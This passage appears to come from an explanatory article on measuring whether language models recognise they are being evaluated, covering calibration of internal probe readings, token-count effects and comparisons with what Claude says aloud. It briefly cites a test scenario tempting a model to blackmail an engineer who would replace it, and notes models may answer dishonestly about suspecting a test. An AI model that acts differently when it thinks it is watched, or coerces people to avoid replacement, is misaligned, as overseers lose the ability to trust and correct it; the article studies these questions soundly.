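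Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean that the model gives a 20% chance to being in a test, and they call the rule of any token out of 50 arbitrary. Some arithmetic shows how much the rule matters. Suppose each description has a 0.45% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The share of conversations with at least one mention among n descriptions is

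1 − (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ

This gives 4% for 10 tokens, 20% for 50 and 59% for 200, although nothing about the model has changed. A figure of 20% could also come from either a model that is certain in one conversation out of five or one that is slightly suspicious in all of them. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Calibrating a reading

Probabilities are calibrated if events with a stated probability of 20% happen 20% of the time:

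P(event | reading = p) = p

Suppose a tool gives the probability that a conversation is a test, and researchers check 300 conversations.

| Reading | Conversations | Actual tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 90 |

Conversations with higher readings are more often tests, so the tool is useful for comparisons, but only the 10% reading is calibrated. The researchers could correct the scale by replacing 20% with 45% and 60% with 90%. The corrected numbers would be good estimates of how likely a conversation is to be a test, but not of what the model believes. If the model really gave a 20% chance to conversations that were tests 45% of the time, the correction would hide its mistake, as the probe for populations did.

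To calibrate a reading against the model's belief, researchers need some behaviour that reveals the belief. For forecasts, they can use the samples. For evaluation awareness, they could offer the model a choice between a reward if the conversation is a test and a reward with a known probability. If the model starts to prefer the second option once that probability passes 20%, its choices fit a belief of 20%.

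Such offers would look like a test, so the researchers would have to take the reading before making the offer. They would also need a graded score at a fixed place in the conversation, because the 50-token rule depends on the number of tokens. They could then fit a curve that maps scores to beliefs on some conversations, ranging from obviously real to obviously staged, and test it on others. They would have to check the method's assumptions that the model's choices are consistent and that the offer doesn't change its belief.

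A calibrated reading can also lose its calibration on new data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained probes on series from 31 real-world datasets, the probes' 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples on other series from the same datasets. The intervals contained 82.1% on datasets left out of the training, and 67.7% when the probes were trained only on synthetic series.

### Confidence inside and confidence in words

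Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the autoencoder's descriptions with what Claude wrote. On 7 of the 10 evaluations where the internal measure exceeded 5%, Claude never mentioned being tested. But in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it, Claude mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

The researchers attribute this partly to chance, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the short passage that mentions a test. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such passages showed no sign that the model was aware of a test. A low internal reading is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

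Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test has other drawbacks. The model can then combine clues it hadn't put together earlier, and its answer may be dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that describing a single activation gives less opportunity to draw new conclusions.

Their comparison concerns how often awareness appears, not how sure a model is of an answer. Torrielli and colleagues' tests of activation oracles come closer to that question, but the confidence they examine is the oracle's own, not that of the model it interprets. The Gemma-2-9B oracle's stated confidence hardly varied, so it was far less informative than the probabilities the oracle gave to the possible words.

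Numerical forecasts would allow a more exact comparison, because the model's sampled forecasts provide a standard for both the internal reading and the model's stated interval. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 forecasts for next month's sales fall between 350 and 480. A probe gives an interval of 352 to 476, but the model states 400 to 420 when asked for a 90% interval. The probe's interval closely matches the spread of the forecasts, while the model's stated interval understates it. Testing which interval better predicts actual sales would require many forecasts with known outcomes.
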